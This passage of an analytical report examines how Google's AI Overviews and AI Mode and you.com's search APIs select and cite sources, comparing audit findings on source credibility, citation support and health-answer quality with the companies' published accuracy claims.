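Xu and colleagues used a score called PC1, which combines ratings by experts and ordinary people into one number between 0 and 1. PC1 stands for "first principal component", the weighted combination of the ratings that captures the most variation among them. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Links in the overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for links on the first page of results.

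Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that sorts news sites into broad classes and may put a careful newspaper and a partisan one in the same class. Xu and colleagues present their finer score as an improvement for this reason. But the finer score can't fully explain their result, because the overviews still scored higher when they repeated the analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.

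The two studies also used different searches. Aral and colleagues ran a fixed set of benchmark questions on a few occasions across 243 countries, while Xu and colleagues used searches trending in the United States. Google may also have changed its choice of sources between the two studies.

The result may also depend on how much of the results page a researcher counts. Xu and colleagues compared the overviews with different portions of the page.

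| Search results counted | Overview links | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First 3 links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First 5 links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First 10 links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Full first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The overviews' average changes slightly from row to row because some searches had no scored link in the shorter lists.)

The full first page of results contained about 32 links on average. Half of all first-page links led to social media, video sites and forums, compared with about one in seven links in the overviews. The overviews' sources were therefore more credible than those on the page as a whole, but slightly less credible than the first few results, which users are most likely to read.

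In another check, Xu and colleagues kept only websites that also appear in a second set of ratings, and the overviews' lead on the PC1 score shrank from 0.122 to 0.008. With a third set, it shrank to 0.005. The most likely reason is that those sets cover mainly news sites and leave out the big social platforms. Among news sites, the overviews and the search results seem about equally credible.

All these comparisons leave out websites without a score, which account for about 40% of the overviews' links and just over half of the links on the first page. The omitted sites include nfl.com, the original source for much of what people want to know about American football. A low or missing score may therefore be a poor guide to whether a site is right for a particular question.

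#### Health pages

In a later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) rated individual pages instead of websites. In September 2026, they sent 3,611 health questions to Google and compared the pages cited in its AI Overviews with the first five ordinary results. They rated the pages on six criteria from two established checklists for health websites, such as whether a page names a qualified author, gives its dates and discloses who paid for it. A program applied the criteria and agreed with human raters on 84% of 174 judgements.

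The pages the overviews cited scored slightly lower than the ordinary results on four of the six criteria and about the same on the other two. The largest difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The overviews cited more commercial health sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more hospitals and government health services. The overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five results.

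The first five results were slightly ahead of the overviews in both this study and the Washington University one, so the two agree better than Agnoli and colleagues' contrast between them suggests. The overviews have a large advantage in the earlier study only when the rest of the page is counted too.

Answers that cited pages meeting more of the criteria were not reliably better. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against lists of points written by doctors, and the grades barely correlated with scores on the two checklists (−0.05 and 0.10). Xu and colleagues likewise found little relation between the credibility of the cited websites and the share of claims that the pages supported. Choosing better sources would help readers who click through, but on this evidence it would not by itself make the answers more accurate or better supported.

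About 9% of the overviews in the health audit cited no sources. The rate was 17.6% for questions the researchers classed as high-risk, such as those about possible emergencies. Unusually long questions accounted for much of this pattern. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, 5.8% of overviews had no citation, and high-risk questions differed less from the rest.

### Pages written by AI

Language models now write many web pages, and AI search engines cite them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, flagged about 16% of these as AI-generated.

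| Engine | Flagged share of cited pages | Flagged pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 1.1 |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 0.7 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 1.1 |

Each engine's share of flagged pages is a low estimate because the total includes pages the researchers couldn't read. ChatGPT had the lowest share but cited about twice as many pages per answer as Gemini, so a user of either would see about one flagged page per question.

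The overall figure depends on the detector's accuracy. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI-generated ones, but it judged 31% of 105 recent articles to be human even though they came from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If all those articles were AI-generated and Pangram missed the same proportion elsewhere, about 23% of cited pages would be AI-generated. The true share could also be lower than the overall figure if Pangram wrongly flagged human-written pages. The human test texts were all written before 2022 and included no government pages or company blogs, so the results may not reflect how Pangram performs on today's mixture of human and AI writing.

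A flagged page may still be reliable. Many of the flagged pages on government sites came from PubMed Central, an American archive of scientific papers, where a researcher may have used AI only to improve the English. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, so their figures measure how often the engines cite AI-generated text but not how often it misleads anyone.

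An AI-generated page can repeat an earlier AI error and make it look like independent evidence. One site with 28 flagged pages, factually.co, describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". Suppose a similar site published a chatbot's unsourced claim that the tower at Marrow Head is 31 metres tall. An AI search engine could then cite that page, and the claim would pass a support check.

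## How you.com tries to prevent unsupported answers

You.com says that its Answer API, a service that developers can call from their own software, checks every citation before returning an answer. According to the documentation, *Answer API Overview*, the check confirms that each citation exists in the source text and supports the answer. You.com has published many accuracy scores for its products, but none measures how well this check works.

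### From YouChat to services for developers

Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, co-founded you.com in 2020. The 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues found that most statements by its first chatbot, YouChat, lacked adequate citations. In November 2023, the company began selling web search to developers of other chatbots. In the press release *You.com Launches API for Web Search and Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Socher said many people had asked for an API that could give up-to-date answers with citations.

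By January 2024, you.com's chat assistant had a research mode that searched more deeply and attached citations to individual points. Socher told Tech Brew, in *How this early LLM researcher is taking on ChatGPT*, that people needed accuracy in the "high-90%" range before they would trust such a product, and implied that you.com had reached it. He did not say how the company measured accuracy.

You.com launched ARI, short for Advanced Research and Insights, in February 2025. ARI is an agent, a system in which a model chooses its own next steps. It reads more than 400 sources and writes a report. ARI Enterprise, released later that year, can also search a customer's internal files. It asks follow-up questions and shows the user a research plan they can change before the work starts.

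*Introducing the You.com Answer API* (Feinstein, 2026) describes five search services that the company sells to developers. The Web Search API returns pages and passages, and the Contents API returns the text of pages the customer has chosen. The Answer API runs a search and writes a short answer with citations. The Research API investigates questions that need several searches, and a fifth service does the same for financial questions.

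You.com describes the citation check as part of its Answer API, so people using its chat assistant can't assume that the links they see have been checked. *You.com Pricing 2026*, a third-party price list, still includes the chat assistant, with a free plan and paid plans at $20 and $200 a month. But in March 2026, Shopifreaks' *You.com co-founder and CTO Bryan McCann leaves to join Anthropic* reported that the company was shifting its focus from consumer search to business customers, and its home page, *Search and inference for AI*, is now aimed at developers.

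### Finding the page and the passage

You.com says it has its own web index, built for language models, and can also crawl pages in real time. *Inside you.com* (2024), a company blog post, says the two provide "unparalleled accuracy and depth" but doesn't say how many pages the index covers or how often the company refreshes it.

The company has disclosed more about how it extracts passages. *Web Search with Highlights* (Sharma, 2026) describes highlights, an option developers can choose instead of the default short snippets. For each query, a model picks out the parts of a page that answer it and returns them word for word, with the most relevant first. Tables keep their headers. Because the model doesn't rewrite the text, it can't change a figure.

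Sharma gives the example "what was nvidia's q2 earnings?". The ordinary snippets from Nvidia's press release covered unsold inventory and accounting definitions, while the highlights gave revenue of $46.7 billion. That figure is for the quarter that ended in July 2025, but Sharma's post appeared in September 2026, when someone asking the question may well have wanted the following year's result. Exact copying keeps the number from being altered but doesn't ensure that the page is current.

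The system can also lose context. If two sentences in the same section are relevant, it merges them into one passage, which could leave out a qualification between them.

Highlights appear to come from a stored copy of the page. For pages that change faster than the index, Sharma recommends a "full page" setting that fetches the live version. Developers can also restrict a search to the past day, week, month or year. If the question says "this week" but the developer has set the limit to a month, the system uses the month, according to you.com's *What Is an AI Answer API?* (2026).

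Sharma tested snippets, highlights and full pages on three sets of questions. Most questions in SimpleQA and RetrievalQA can be answered with a single fact. FRAMES has 824 questions that require combining information from several sources.

| Test | Snippets | Highlights | Full page |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 81.68% | 95.17% | 88.98% |
| RetrievalQA | 63.91% | 66.93% | 63.77% |
| FRAMES | 80.58% | 82.04% | 82.77% |

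This comparison is the best evidence you.com has published for any of its methods, because it tests three ways of extracting text on the same questions. On SimpleQA, highlights cut the share of wrong answers from about 18% to 5%. They also beat full pages, which suggests that extra text can make a fact harder for the model to find. The benefit nearly disappears on FRAMES, where full pages did slightly better, by about six questions. Sharma considers that difference too small to distinguish from the usual variation between runs.

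### Checking claims and citations

In *AI Hallucinations 101* (2025), you.com said it had a "patent-pending" system that checked facts by searching the internet and comparing several sources. The post doesn't explain what happens when the sources disagree, and it reports no test of the system, so it doesn't show that the fact-checking works.

The company has been more specific about the Answer API. Shaw (2026) lists its steps in *The Model Is the Cheapest Part of a Grounded Answer*. The system retrieves pages, splits them into chunks, ranks the chunks and selects highlights. A model writes an answer from the highlights, and the system then checks the answer in two ways.

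The first check is whether each quoted excerpt appears word for word in the text that the model received. Ordinary software can catch an invented or altered quotation by comparing the characters. A customer can repeat the check by looking for the excerpt on the cited page, as long as the page hasn't changed.

The second check is whether the excerpt supports the claim. Shaw doesn't say what makes this judgement, how strict it is or how often it is wrong. Automatic judges can differ a great deal, as Goo and colleagues found when they had five grade the same answers. Shaw also doesn't explain what happens to a claim that fails. The system could delete the claim, rewrite it or withhold the whole answer.

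You.com's descriptions of the check vary. *What Is an AI Answer API?* first says that the system should verify that a passage supports the claim. Later it says that the API checks whether each citation "corresponds to a verbatim excerpt from the cited page", which is only the first check. It also defines citation precision both as whether a source supports the claim attached to it, which is the usual definition, and as whether the excerpt appears on the page. An engine could score 100% under the second definition with quotations unrelated to its claims.

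Shaw also writes that the model "does not draw on world knowledge". A general language model can't set aside its training on request, so this is better read as what the company instructs the model to do. Anand (2026), another you.com employee, is more cautious, writing in *AI Hallucination Prevention and How RAG Helps* that no current method eliminates hallucinations, even with good sources, because both retrieval and the model that writes the answer can fail.

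#### The aurora example

Feinstein's launch post shows the API's two-sentence answer about what causes the aurora borealis, with three citations after the second sentence. Under Liu and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence rule, the first sentence would have no support. If the citations cover both sentences, the three excerpts together support the answer fairly well.

But one of the three comes from the blog of a company that sells winter coats. Earth's magnetic field is about twice as strong at the poles as at the equator, but the excerpt says that electrons can enter the atmosphere at the poles because the field is weaker there. The answer did not repeat this mistake, but if it had, the claim would have passed both checks, because the excerpt is genuine and supports it.

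The same example appears in the documentation without the coat seller. The answer still says that the magnetic field funnels particles towards the poles, but neither of the two remaining excerpts mentions this. Someone may have shortened the example for display, but a reader could not confirm this claim from the excerpts.

The documentation advises customers in law, finance and medicine to add their own step that follows each link and checks the excerpts before they show a claim to users.

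#### Links to the exact passage

Anand writes that users should be able to reach the cited passage in one click and not have to "hunt through a 50-page document". This is advice to developers who build citation systems, and you.com doesn't document it as a feature of its own product. In the examples, the Answer API returns an ordinary web address and separate excerpts. A developer could use an excerpt to build a link that opens at the right paragraph, or display it next to the claim. If the developer does neither, the user gets a link to the top of the page.

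### One agent working for up to 1,000 turns

The Answer API is for questions that a single search can settle. For harder ones, the Research API uses an agent that repeatedly searches, reads and decides what to do next. *Introducing the You.com Research API* (2026) says the longest investigations run for more than 1,000 turns and use up to 10 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The customer sets the agent's budget by picking one of five effort levels.

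No model can read that much text at once, so the system hides or condenses earlier material as it goes. You.com says this lets the agent keep track of what it has found, what it has verified and what is still unresolved. It also says the agent spends more time on ambiguous, high-stakes claims than on clear, well-sourced ones. You.com has not published either method, or a test of how often a condensed note loses a qualification or the name of its source page.

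A July 2026 update also lets the agent operate a browser and run code to analyse files (Shaw, 2026, *The You.com Research API Frontier Tier Reaches a New Level*). In the browser it can, for example, open a menu or click through to a table that an ordinary download would miss. Both abilities should reduce the number of facts the agent fails to find.

An example from You.com shows how more effort can improve an answer. The question was which cities' air quality had improved most over the past ten years. At the standard level, the answer gave Beijing's fine-particle pollution only for 2013 to 2017, less than half of the period. At the second-highest level, it covered 2013 to 2023 and reported a fall of 60% to 65%. But that answer's paragraph on London has no citations and ends by saying that the response "aligns with available studies". You.com abridged both answers and may have cut the citations,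 but as printed, the second-highest level gives readers less to check about London than the standard level does.

Longer research may make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues found that citation support fell sharply when they let models make many more tool calls. They did not test you.com's agent, which may handle its notes better, but you.com sells 1,000-turn investigations, so it has good reason to measure whether citation support falls in its longer runs.

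### Why the published scores are not one trend

You.com's headline scores rise from 77.84% in August 2025 to 94.35% in July 2026 and 95.17% in September 2026, but they come from different products, tests and measures.

| Date | Service | Test and measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Search API, snippets | SimpleQA, accuracy | 77.84% |
| February 2026 | Research API, highest level | DeepSearchQA, accuracy | 83.67% |
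| February 2026 | Research API, highest level | DeepSearchQA, F1 | 93.16% |
| April 2026 | Web Search API | SimpleQA, accuracy | 92.09% |
| July 2026 | Research API, highest level | DeepSearchQA, accuracy | 86.61% |
| July 2026 | Research API, highest level | DeepSearchQA, F1 | 94.35% |
| August 2026 | Answer API | SimpleQA, accuracy | 93.48% |
| September 2026 | Web Search API, snippets | SimpleQA, accuracy | 81.68% |
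| September 2026 | Web Search API, highlights | SimpleQA, accuracy | 95.17% |

The first score measures how useful the search results were to a small model. For *Search API for the Agentic Era* (2025), you.com gave its snippets to GPT-4o mini, which wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1 graded them. A stronger model might have scored higher with the same snippets. The most comparable later figure, 81.68% for snippets in September 2026, is less than 4 points higher. Most of the apparent rise to 95.17% therefore comes from switching from snippets to highlights, not from steady improvement in the same service.

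*You.com vs. Tavily*, a page on which the company compares itself with a competitor, reports an April accuracy score of 92.09% for You.com's Web Search API. That test almost certainly used a different set-up from the snippets test in September, because otherwise accuracy would have fallen by 10 points in five months.

FRAMES scores vary even more. *Web Search API Evaluation* (2026), a you.com guide for customers, reports that the company's published results for several suppliers, using search alone, range from 19.30% to 39.93%. Sharma's post, published three days earlier, gives at least 80% for all three of you.com's extraction settings. The most likely reason for the difference is that Sharma's model could search several times for each question, although Sharma doesn't say so directly.

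#### DeepSearchQA

Google DeepMind built the DeepSearchQA test from 900 prompts in 17 fields. Many of the prompts ask for a complete list, such as all clinical trials of mRNA vaccines that began in 2024. According to *DeepSearchQA* (2026), an agent has to assemble the list from many pages, recognise when two entries refer to the same thing, and decide when to stop looking. Deciding when to stop is hard because the agent has no certain way to check that the list is complete.

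Accuracy on this test counts only answers that are completely right. F1 gives partial credit by combining precision (the share of listed items that belong there) with recall (the share of correct items that the agent found). Both measure the items in a list, not citations. If an agent finds nine of ten correct items and adds one that doesn't belong, its F1 for that prompt is 90%, but its accuracy is zero.

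Between February and July, you.com's accuracy rose by 2.9 points and its F1 by 1.2. Comparing the February accuracy of 83.67% with the July F1 of 94.35% would suggest a gain of more than 10 points, but these are different measures. With 900 prompts, a 2.9-point difference in accuracy is close to what chance could produce. So is you.com's lead in February, when it ranked first and the next system scored 81.9%.

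These scores also come from the most expensive effort level, which cost $1,200 per 1,000 questions in July. The Answer API costs $5 per 1,000, so its customers should not expect similar performance on long research questions.

You.com's customer guide recommends that customers count failed requests when they measure accuracy, but the program that analyses the company's published search results leaves them out. If 3 of 100 requests fail and 92 of the other 97 answers are right, the program reports 94.8% accuracy, although users got a correct answer only 92% of the time. Counting failures is also sensible when reading the company's own results.

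### Comparisons with competitors

For its first detailed comparison, in February 2024, you.com hired Invisible Technologies to compare eight chat products on 120 queries. The raters didn't know who was running the study. According to *Inside you.com*, you.com's paid agents beat ChatGPT-4 and Perplexity Pro on factual accuracy and overall preference. But you.com had three paid agents in the study, and for each query it compared "the optimal Premium Agent" with a single product from each competitor. If "optimal" means the one that gave the best response, you.com would have won about three-quarters of the comparisons even if all the products were equally good. None of the raters' five criteria covered citations; "faithfulness" meant following the user's instructions.

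VentureBeat reports that ARI Enterprise won 76% of its comparisons with OpenAI's Deep Research in 2025 and lost 14%, with the rest tied. You.com wrote the 102 questions itself, for a test of business research called DeepConsult, and used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. There were 612 comparisons, an average of six per question, so the result rests on far fewer than 612 independent cases.

ARI's biggest leads were in writing quality and following instructions, which matter to a consultant but don't show that a report is accurate. ARI also scored 80% on FRAMES, which does test facts. It cited an average of 162 sources per report, compared with OpenAI's 45. More citations give a reader more places to check, but they help only if they support the text. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues later found that 72% of citations in you.com's deep research mode did. If the same share of ARI's 162 citations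 supported the text, about 45 would not.

#### Tests by outsiders

Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI systems, ran a more rigorous comparison. *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) tested four models on 1,329 questions about news events. Two of the models answered with you.com's search and also with their own company's search tool.

| Model | With you.com's search | With its own company's search |
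|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 84.82% | 81.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 79.23% | 78.78% |

The difference is larger than chance would explain for GPT-5.6 Terra, but not for Claude. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 117 questions correctly only with you.com's search and 69 only with OpenAI's.

Sharma's post describes one of the wins. The question was the sum of two numbers from Carlos Alcaraz's tennis career, 24 and 22. With you.com's search, the model found both. With the built-in search, it never found the 24, so it used 22 twice and answered 44. Braintrust also reports the opposite case, which Sharma leaves out. The question was how many more novels the Booker Prize had received than its judges had considered. With you.com's search, the model used 153 for both figures and answered zero. With the built-in search, it gave the correct answer, 18.

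Braintrust's results support Shaw's argument that accuracy depends more on the search than on the model. The four models scored between 3% and 51% without search, and between 79% and 85% with you.com's search. Raising the limit from five web and five news results to twenty of each clearly improved accuracy for only two models, and it lowered the share of retrieved text that helped to answer the question.

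The events were 8 to 16 months old, so the test doesn't show how you.com handles same-day news. It also ran each question only once per set-up. In a smaller outside test, listed on Hugging Face's *You (extraction_mode=highlights)*, you.com's highlights scored 90.7% on 300 news questions. The organisers keep those questions private, which prevents an engine from finding the answers online, but the small sample gives the score a margin of error of about 3 points.

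### The missing citation score

SimpleQA, FRAMES, DeepSearchQA and the Braintrust test all grade the final answer. Braintrust also measured how much of the retrieved text was useful, but not whether a citation supported the sentence it was attached to. You.com warns in its customer guide that "an accurate answer can still cite an irrelevant page."

Two you.com posts recommend measuring this, but neither gives a score for the company's own products. Anand lists citation accuracy among four figures that companies should track. *What Is an AI Answer API?* recommends that customers collect 50 to 100 questions, have a second model judge whether each excerpt supports its claim, and follow the scores over time. The post calls this "faithfulness", although the test measures support, not whether the model used the page.

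The suggested procedure is also lenient. It sends an answer to a human reviewer only if more than one citation fails or is uncertain, so an answer with a single unsupported citation would get through without review. In a short answer about a medicine, that citation could be the only one that matters.

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues graded citations from the ordinary search products of you.com, Microsoft and Perplexity. They found that citation accuracy was low and that 23% to 47% of claims lacked support. you.com launched the Answer API a year later, so the study did not test the API's citation check. The API returns the excerpts with each answer, and at half a cent per answer, collecting a few thousand for human raters to judge would cost very little.

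## How Google grounds AI Overviews and decides when to show them

Google tries to prevent errors in AI Overviews in two main ways. It has a language model write each overview from pages its search engine has found, and it shows no overview when it has too little confidence in the answer. Google has explained both methods in outline but has published few figures on how well they work.

### A Gemini model tied to the search engine

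Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customised Gemini model that works with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. The ranking systems find pages in the index, the model writes the summary, and the links lead to pages that support it. Google says that, because of this design, AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", or make things up, in the ways that other products built on language models might. The 2026 audits by Oumi and by Xu and colleagues found that between 11% and 33% of claims lacked support, although an unsupported claim isn't always an invented one.

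Some unsupported claims may come from the design. An overview can take a correct fact from one of Google's databases that doesn't appear on any page it cites. The weather overviews in the Washington University study had this problem because they drew on a live feed.

Google also says that "top web results" back up its overviews, but the overviews often cite sites that don't appear on the first page of results. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8% of the domains an overview cited were nowhere on that page, and only 31.5% were among the first five results. The 31.5% figure is less striking than it looks, because an overview that cites eight domains can have at most five of them in the top five.

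Xu and colleagues conclude that Google uses different criteria to select sources for overviews than to rank results. Extra searches could also explain why overviews cite pages from outside the first page of results, because a page that ranks low for the user's query may rank first for a related one. In Google's 2023 patent, the system can add pages that answer related queries if the first results are poor or too similar. The cited pages from outside the first page came from slightly more credible sites than the other cited pages, and only 3.4% of them were on social media, video sites or forums, compared with 18.5% of the others.

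In November 2026, Google published *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which explains to website owners how Google chooses links, how it checks that responses and links are accurate, and what publishers can do if it misattributes their work. According to Petrarca's *Google's New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages* (2026), the document confirms that a customised Gemini model still works alongside the ranking and quality systems. The basic design has therefore stayed the same since at least 2025.

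### How AI Mode differs

AI Mode began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers. It splits a question into subtopics and searches the web, the Knowledge Graph and Google's shopping data for all of them at once. Google warned that AI Mode and AI Overviews would probably give different answers and links for the same query, so an audit of one can't replace an audit of the other.

More searches give the model more chances to find a good page, but the quality of each search matters too. US antitrust filings describe a Google system called FastSearch, which is faster than the full search engine but returns lower-quality results. Google has not confirmed whether AI Mode uses it, according to PPC Land.

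Google also trained AI Mode's model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its sources support. These two aims can conflict. For example, the travel blog's date of 1934 for the lamp at Marrow Head is wrong, but an answer that repeats it has a source to support it. In its account, Google doesn't explain how the training balances the two aims or give error rates from before and after the training.

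AI Mode can also misinterpret follow-up questions. If someone asks it to compare cats and dogs and then asks "Which one lives longer?", it should search for the lifespans of cats and dogs. Google acknowledges that AI Mode sometimes loses the context, or carries it over into a question that the user meant to be separate. The model may then report its sources accurately but answer the wrong question. Wording can also affect the answer. Google says, for example, that "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" may get different responses.

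### The patent's check on each part of a summary

The patent, *Generative summaries for search results*, describes in more detail how a summary could be linked to sources that support it. Google applied for it in March 2023, more than a year before AI Overviews launched, so the product may work differently.

After writing a summary, the system compares each portion with candidate pages and adds a link when the meanings are close enough. It can stop after a set number of pages for each portion, and it can link a portion to more than one matching page. It then displays the summary with any links it has found.

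None of these steps removes a portion of the summary that no page backs up. If no page matches the sentence about the 31-metre tower at Marrow Head, for example, the sentence stays in the summary without a link. A careful reader could take the missing link as a warning.

The patent also describes having the model attach links as it writes, using a short label such as "S1" for each page, so it doesn't show which of the two methods Google's products use.

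The system can also use a separate measure of confidence to decide whether to show a summary. It can take this measure from the model's output or calculate it from the matching pages. Four matching pages give more confidence than one, and trustworthy pages count for more. If confidence is high, the system can initially show the summary without the ordinary results. With medium confidence it shows both, and with low confidence only the results. The patent also suggests colouring parts of the summary green, orange or red to indicate confidence, although Google's 2025 account of AI Overviews mentions no such ratings.

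Counting pages works well only if the pages are independent. If three travel sites copy the wrong date from the blog about Marrow Head, the system will find four matching pages and assign higher confidence to the error. The method in the patent gives trustworthy pages more weight, which helps, but a satirical article on a company's website can get past that safeguard too.

### Glue, rocks and the fixes of May 2024

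Within weeks of the US launch of AI Overviews, someone asked how many rocks they should eat, and the overview recommended at least one small rock a day. PC Gamer reported that the advice came from a satirical article in The Onion. Google explained in *AI Overviews*, a blog post from late May 2024, that a maker of geological software had republished the article on its website. Practically nobody had asked the question before, and hardly anyone had written about it seriously. Google calls this a "data void". The overview repeated the page accurately and linked to it, so checking the claim against its source would have found nothing wrong.

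Another overview suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google blamed such errors on sarcastic forum posts. In a few other cases, the system had misread the language on a page. Google also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes, and it described four kinds. The evidence for them is uneven.

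Google built better ways to detect nonsensical queries that shouldn't get an overview, and it limited the use of satire and humour. In March 2025 it wrote that it had made "strong improvements" in detecting satire, but it gave no figures. The large audits of 2026 didn't test this separately.

**Forum posts.** Google reduced its use of user-written material where it could lead to misleading advice. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues found that Reddit accounted for only 0.87% of the links in AI Overviews. Social media, video sites and forums together made up a much smaller share of those links than of ordinary search results. These findings are consistent with the change having worked, but there is no comparable figure from before May 2024. A low share of links also doesn't show that the remaining posts are good. *Google Search*, a test by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews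 media for children, found that AI Overviews and AI Mode treated forums and social posts as being as authoritative as medical institutions.

Google restricted AI Overviews for queries where they "were not proving to be as helpful". It didn't list those queries or say how it measured helpfulness, so outsiders can't test the change.

**News and health.** Google said it already aimed not to show overviews for hard news, where facts change quickly, and it tightened the conditions for health queries. Later data show how often overviews appear for these subjects, but not how often they did before the change.

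The post claims that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts that Google places above some results, but it gives no accuracy figure for either. It also reports that Google found a policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so an overview with a wrong date wouldn't count. It also counts each different query once, however many people searched for it.

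### Withholding an overview

Three of the four kinds of fix prevent errors at least partly by showing no overview. Without an overview, the user who asked about rocks would still have seen the ordinary search results. These might have included the original article on The Onion's site, where a reader would be more likely to recognise the joke.

Google says it shows an overview when a summary would add something to the ordinary results and when it has high confidence in the quality of the answer. It tries to avoid overviews on explicit or dangerous topics and in data voids, and they may not appear for breaking news. The patent also describes withholding an overview when the search results are already good enough.

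Google doesn't publish its thresholds for showing AI Overviews, so researchers infer them from which searches produce one. Xu and colleagues did this with trending searches in the United States in March and April 2026.

| Searches | Number | With an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55,393 | 13.7% |
| Phrased as questions | 4,198 | 64.7% |
| Not phrased as questions | 51,195 | 9.5% |
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 46.1% |
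| Science | 1,560 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Sport | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 9.6% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |

The wording of a search made the largest difference. Overviews appeared for 84.3% of searches beginning with "how" and 47.9% of those beginning with "who". Longer searches also triggered overviews more often, even when they weren't questions. The overall rate of 13.7% depends heavily on the sample, in which fewer than 8% of searches were questions. If half had been questions, and the rates for questions and other searches had stayed the same, overviews would have appeared for about 37%.

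The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics. A shortage of political questions can't fully explain it, because the rate is lower even than for searches that aren't questions. Short searches might explain it, because many political searches may be just a politician's name, and overviews appeared for only 3.4% of two-word searches.

Overviews appeared for 26.6% of the 278 health searches, almost twice the rate in the whole sample, so Google hasn't withdrawn them from health searches in general. Xu and colleagues take the higher rate as a sign that Google doesn't apply its caution evenly. But if 31% of the health searches were questions, the average rates for questions and other searches would produce the same figure. The figure also has a margin of error of about 5 points.

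Google doesn't withhold AI Overviews from all major news. On 2 April 2026, when NASA launched the Artemis II mission around the Moon, 32.1% of trending searches produced an overview, more than twice the average. Many of those searches may have been for settled background information. But overviews also appeared for 27 of the 30 questions about false stories in NPR's test with NewsGuard, so Google doesn't reliably withhold them on contested subjects.

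None of these rates shows whether withholding some overviews makes the rest more accurate. Xu and colleagues found no clear relation between how often overviews appeared in a category and how well their sources supported them, but that comparison can't answer this because nobody outside Google sees the withheld overviews. Google could grade samples of both withheld and shown overviews. If the withheld ones contained many more errors, the method would be working, but if both groups were about equally accurate, Google would be removing useful answers for little benefit.

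When Google launched AI Mode, it said the feature would answer far more queries than AI Overviews, and still more as the company gained confidence in it. When confidence is low, AI Mode is supposed to show a list of links instead, most often for queries about current events.

### The health summaries removed in January 2026

Google says it sets a higher bar for showing supporting information from trustworthy sources when searches are about health or money, and that its overviews for these searches often advise people to consult an expert. A Guardian investigation published in January 2026 found overviews that gave misleading health advice. One told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts told the newspaper that patients need the opposite, because many struggle to take in enough calories to tolerate treatment. Another overview listed normal ranges for liver blood tests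 without allowing for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease could have wrongly concluded they were healthy.

Google then removed the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. When the Guardian tried variations such as "lft reference range", overviews still appeared. Google said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites.

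That defence may be correct without addressing the problem. An overview can exactly copy a range from a hospital's page that is right for that hospital's own laboratory and patients. The claim would pass a support check but could mislead a reader to whom the range doesn't apply. In the Washington University study, health had the highest rate of support of any category, at 94.8%, but that rate doesn't measure errors of this kind.

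The removals also differ from the approach Google described in 2024, when it said it didn't simply "fix" queries one by one. The Guardian's repeat searches are a small test but direct evidence that this fix covered only some wordings of the question. As for the higher bar, Agnoli and colleagues found in September 2026 that about 9% of overviews on health questions cited no source.

### Links, labels and models since 2025

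Several of Google's later changes leave more checking to the reader. In April 2025, AI Overviews had a small notice saying "Check important info". By November, Google was testing a larger one that advised people to check information in several places, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025). Users can't turn the overviews off, but they can choose a "Web" filter after a search to see only text links, as Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains.

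In May 2026, Budaraju's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* announced changes to the links in AI Overviews and AI Mode. One change adds suggestions at the end of a response, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026). Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search* reports that AI Overviews now support Preferred Sources, a setting that lets users choose the outlets they want to see more often, and that Google is showing its "Highly Cited" label, which marks original reporting, more widely across search results.

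These features may help readers find the original publisher. They don't check whether an article supports the sentence beside it, and a user's preferred source may be unreliable. The features' value also depends on people opening the links. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, but that figure doesn't show how often people opened the links inside the overviews. No audit has compared AI Overviews before and after the new links were added. Oumi and Xu's team both collected their data before May 2026, while Agnoli's team collected theirs afterwards, using different questions and criteria.

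In June 2026, the UK's competition regulator required Google to let websites opt out of its AI search features and to attribute content more clearly (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). During the Washington University study a few months earlier, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only with settings that also affected their ordinary search results. The new choice is fairer to publishers, but it could weaken the answers, because if many careful news sites opt out, the model will have to rely on the remaining sites.

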